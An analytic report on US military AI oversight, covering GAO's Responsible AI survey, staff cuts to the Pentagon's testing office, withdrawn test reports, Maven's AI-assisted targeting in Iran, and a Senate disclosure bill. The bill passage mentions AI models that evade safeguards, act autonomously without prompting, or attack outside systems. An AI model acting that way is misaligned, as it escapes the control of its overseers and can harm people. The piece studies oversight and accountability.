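GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the department. Even if it had drawn them at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 17% to 69% of the Pentagon's uses of AI. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, had counted 378 uses by February 2026, but its officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher. The officials who answered GAO's questions were describing their own projects and had little reason to invent gaps, so the gaps they reported are more credible than their assurances.

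Two components described problems that directly affect explainability and record-keeping. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Without that information, a programme can't complete a useful data card, and its testers can't check whether test images resemble the training data. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so its staff could read the department's advice on testing but could not run the tools on the networks that hold their most sensitive systems.

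Few people are available to help the department's components with Responsible AI. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts in CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council in which components share Responsible AI problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a gap that covered most of the survey period. CDAO blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. In April 2026, CDAO's records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were unfinished.

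GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so the delay shows little about its intentions. Staffing is a better test than the charter of whether the department means to follow the advice, because a charter is easy to write.

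The officials also answered before the January 2026 strategy, which included a 30-day target for new models and a board for waiving rules, so their answers can't show how the strategy affected testing.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Most operational testers belong to the armed services, whose leaders usually want to field their new systems. Congress therefore created a separate office in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the services' tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Legislators had in mind cases such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam.

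In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts before and after.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
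| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites GAO for a higher starting figure of 126 posts. The difference may come from units missing from the table. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. On either count, the office lost about two-thirds to three-quarters of its civilian posts, then regained 15.

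The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts don't explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the list shrank proportionally less than the staff did. Based on the posts in the table, there were about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. The workload per post probably rose by more than this, because Hegseth's order also ended contractor support.

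The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They mentioned gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. An officer who doesn't know how jamming affects a video link may not notice that a resilience test used a weak jammer. A contractor also managed the test data, and a halt to work on its contract disrupted the officers' access for about two months.

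The action officers believe the cuts raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Commanders can plan around a weakness only if they know about it. GAO reported this risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a shortfall. This is weak reassurance, because auditors work largely from documents, where undocumented faults are hard to find.

Few AI tools depend on this office directly. The oversight list consists of weapon programmes, and software like the invented detector would rarely be on it. Fast purchases are often left off it too. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. AI products seem likely candidates for this route because their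 models go out of date quickly.

Hegseth justified the cuts partly by projected savings of $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth also argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons "in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that troops are in danger while they wait for better equipment. That argument is reasonable for faults that users will notice, but not for faults they won't, such as a detector missing a truck.

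Congress has objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

### Test reports behind a login

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports that the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026 (POGO, 2026). Readers now need a military access card to reach the official collection. The office's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026), had come out only in March.

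The Pentagon's reason was that enemies could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The danger is real, since one report might mention that a sensor works poorly in dust, another that a vehicle relies on that sensor, and a third that a brigade has received the vehicle. Each fact is of little use alone, but language models have made it easy to search thousands of pages for such combinations.

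Removing the old reports does little to keep them from enemies, though, because any serious enemy could have copied them at any time in 25 years. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone with the direct address could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, and it has since posted its own copies. The argument for withholding future reports is stronger, but a defence official did not make clear to Responsible Statecraft whether the public would get those.

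The law also limits what the Pentagon can withhold. If the office's annual report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to publish such reports, and says the removal appears to violate it. Critics quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) see the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight while military spending rises. The public evidence doesn't establish the motive, but the office could have shortened or delayed only the most revealing entries.

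### Maven in the Iran campaign

The largest known wartime use of an American AI system is that of the Maven Smart System in Iran. It is also one of the hardest to assess, because officials have described what Maven does and how many targets American forces hit but have said almost nothing about its mistakes.

On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command announced that American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he credited "advanced AI tools" with shortening work from hours or days to seconds, and promised that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name any system. The next day Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told a conference held by Maven's supplier, Palantir, that staff could now identify a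 target, plan the strike and order it in one system instead of eight or nine. In April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association, and maintained that all of them were legitimate military targets.

Press reports go further, but they rely mostly on unnamed sources. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven, using Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude had become part of Maven in late 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders could ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, for example, and it could read damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. A dispute over restrictions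 on military use later led the Pentagon to bar Anthropic and turn to other suppliers. Any test results for Maven with Claude would not automatically apply to Maven with a different model.

The total of 13,000 counts targets, not AI recommendations. The public doesn't know how many of those targets Maven proposed, how many came from lists that planners had prepared before the war, or how many of Maven's proposals people rejected. The share rejected would be especially informative. If reviewers accepted 999 of every 1,000 proposals, either the proposals were excellent or the review was a formality. An auditor could find out which by planting some wrong proposals and checking whether reviewers rejected them.

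The pace of strikes does not prove that people reviewed them carelessly. The White House figures average about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. If two people spent half an hour on each target, the reviews would take 342 hours of work a day, which 43 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets by press counts, would have needed 125 people or more. A large headquarters could supply them. Cooper's promise about final decisions does not cover whether Central Command did so or how long each review took.

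Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. This is plausible, but none of them offered a measurement. Steven Feldstein, one of those officials, also argued that the systems maximise the number of targets and that leaders had mistaken this for progress towards victory, a criticism that would apply even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

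The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and neither appears to have published any error rates since. The school at Minab shows that at least one serious targeting error occurred during the campaign, but one known error gives almost no information about the rate. If 1 in 500 of the 13,000 targets was wrong, American forces hit 26 wrong targets, most of which might never have attracted a UN investigation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 500, investigators would have to check about 1,500 randomly chosen strikes and find no error.

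The public knows even less about Maven's records, so nobody outside the government can tell whether investigators could replay one of its recommendations.

Evidence from an earlier war casts some doubt on the benefits. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of American strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI into targeting. A version for the Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports no evidence for advocates' claims that the technology made strikes more accurate. These findings weaken the claims but don't establish that AI caused the additional deaths, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places attacked can all change over the same years. A fairer comparison would count civilian deaths per strike, for similar targets, with and without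 AI, which again requires records of which strikes used it.

### What secrecy protects, and who can look behind it

Some of this information should stay secret, including the conditions in which a system fails, the countermeasures that a red team found most effective, and the targets not yet struck. A target record can also reveal which sensor detected the target or which telephone was tapped.

Other facts give an enemy little help. The Pentagon could disclose how many AI systems it has in service, who is accountable for each, whether anyone independent of the supplier tested it, and whether it keeps a record of every recommendation. It could also publish some error rates if it combined results from different conditions or delayed publication by a year or two. A statement that the hypothetical detector met its contract on 400 withheld vehicles would show voters that somebody had checked it,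 without revealing how to hide a truck.

For everything else, the public has to rely on people with security clearances, such as the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general released a redacted version of its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which examined how CDAO governs and buys AI. The inspector general labels a recommendation "resolved" when managers agree to act on it and "closed" only after inspectors have verified the action. The evaluation listed one recommendation to CDAO's chief as closed and another as only resolved. GAO uses a similar method, which is why its two October recommendations remained open after the Pentagon had agreed to them.

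Auditors could also make a simple check of Maven's records without publishing any targets. They would pick 200 strikes at random from the Iran campaign and ask for the complete decision record of each: the sources and their dates, the software version, the recommendation if there was one, and the time the reviewer took. If all 200 were complete, the share of strikes with incomplete records would probably be below 1.5%. The public report would need only that number, whether the result was good or bad. Someone outside Central Command would have to draw the sample, and the auditors would need a separate list of strikes, such as records of weapons fired, in case some strikes were missing from Maven.

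Internal checks can also fail. The Pentagon can control what auditors publish, and in July 2026 it blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled unclassified information. Auditors may also lack the time or expertise to question a vendor's explanation of its model, and missing records limit what inspectors can examine.

Legislators on the armed services committees can read classified reports, question officials and refuse funding, but their powers depend heavily on which party holds the majority. Warren and Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office and asked for answers by 26 August. Their party was then in the minority, so they could not make a committee compel a reply.

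In Britain, risk owners decide for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient, so auditors using a survey like GAO's could find every requirement met and still miss a risk owner who had accepted weak evidence. The auditors would learn more by giving the same evidence to several risk owners and comparing their decisions.

### A Senate bill on AI contractors

Auditors and programme offices depend on suppliers for much of what they know about a commercial model. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed to make the largest suppliers report more. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the regulations (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

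The rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions. These companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights and training. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

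Such reports would help testers. If a supplier disclosed that a model had attacked outside systems during an exercise, a programme could add that scenario to its own tests and remove permissions in the meantime. The deadlines matter because a model may already be in use on a military network when its maker discovers the problem.

The bill would still not address much of the requirements problem. It is mainly about security, and the disclosures that Vincent describes would not necessarily tell the Air Force what data a supplier used in training. A small company that built the hypothetical detector under a $20 million contract would be exempt. Companies would report on themselves, to the Pentagon, not the public. The seven-day limit starts only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so a slow internal review could delay a report considerably. Suppliers' reports also would not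 have revealed an outdated entry in the military's map or a rushed review by its staff.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
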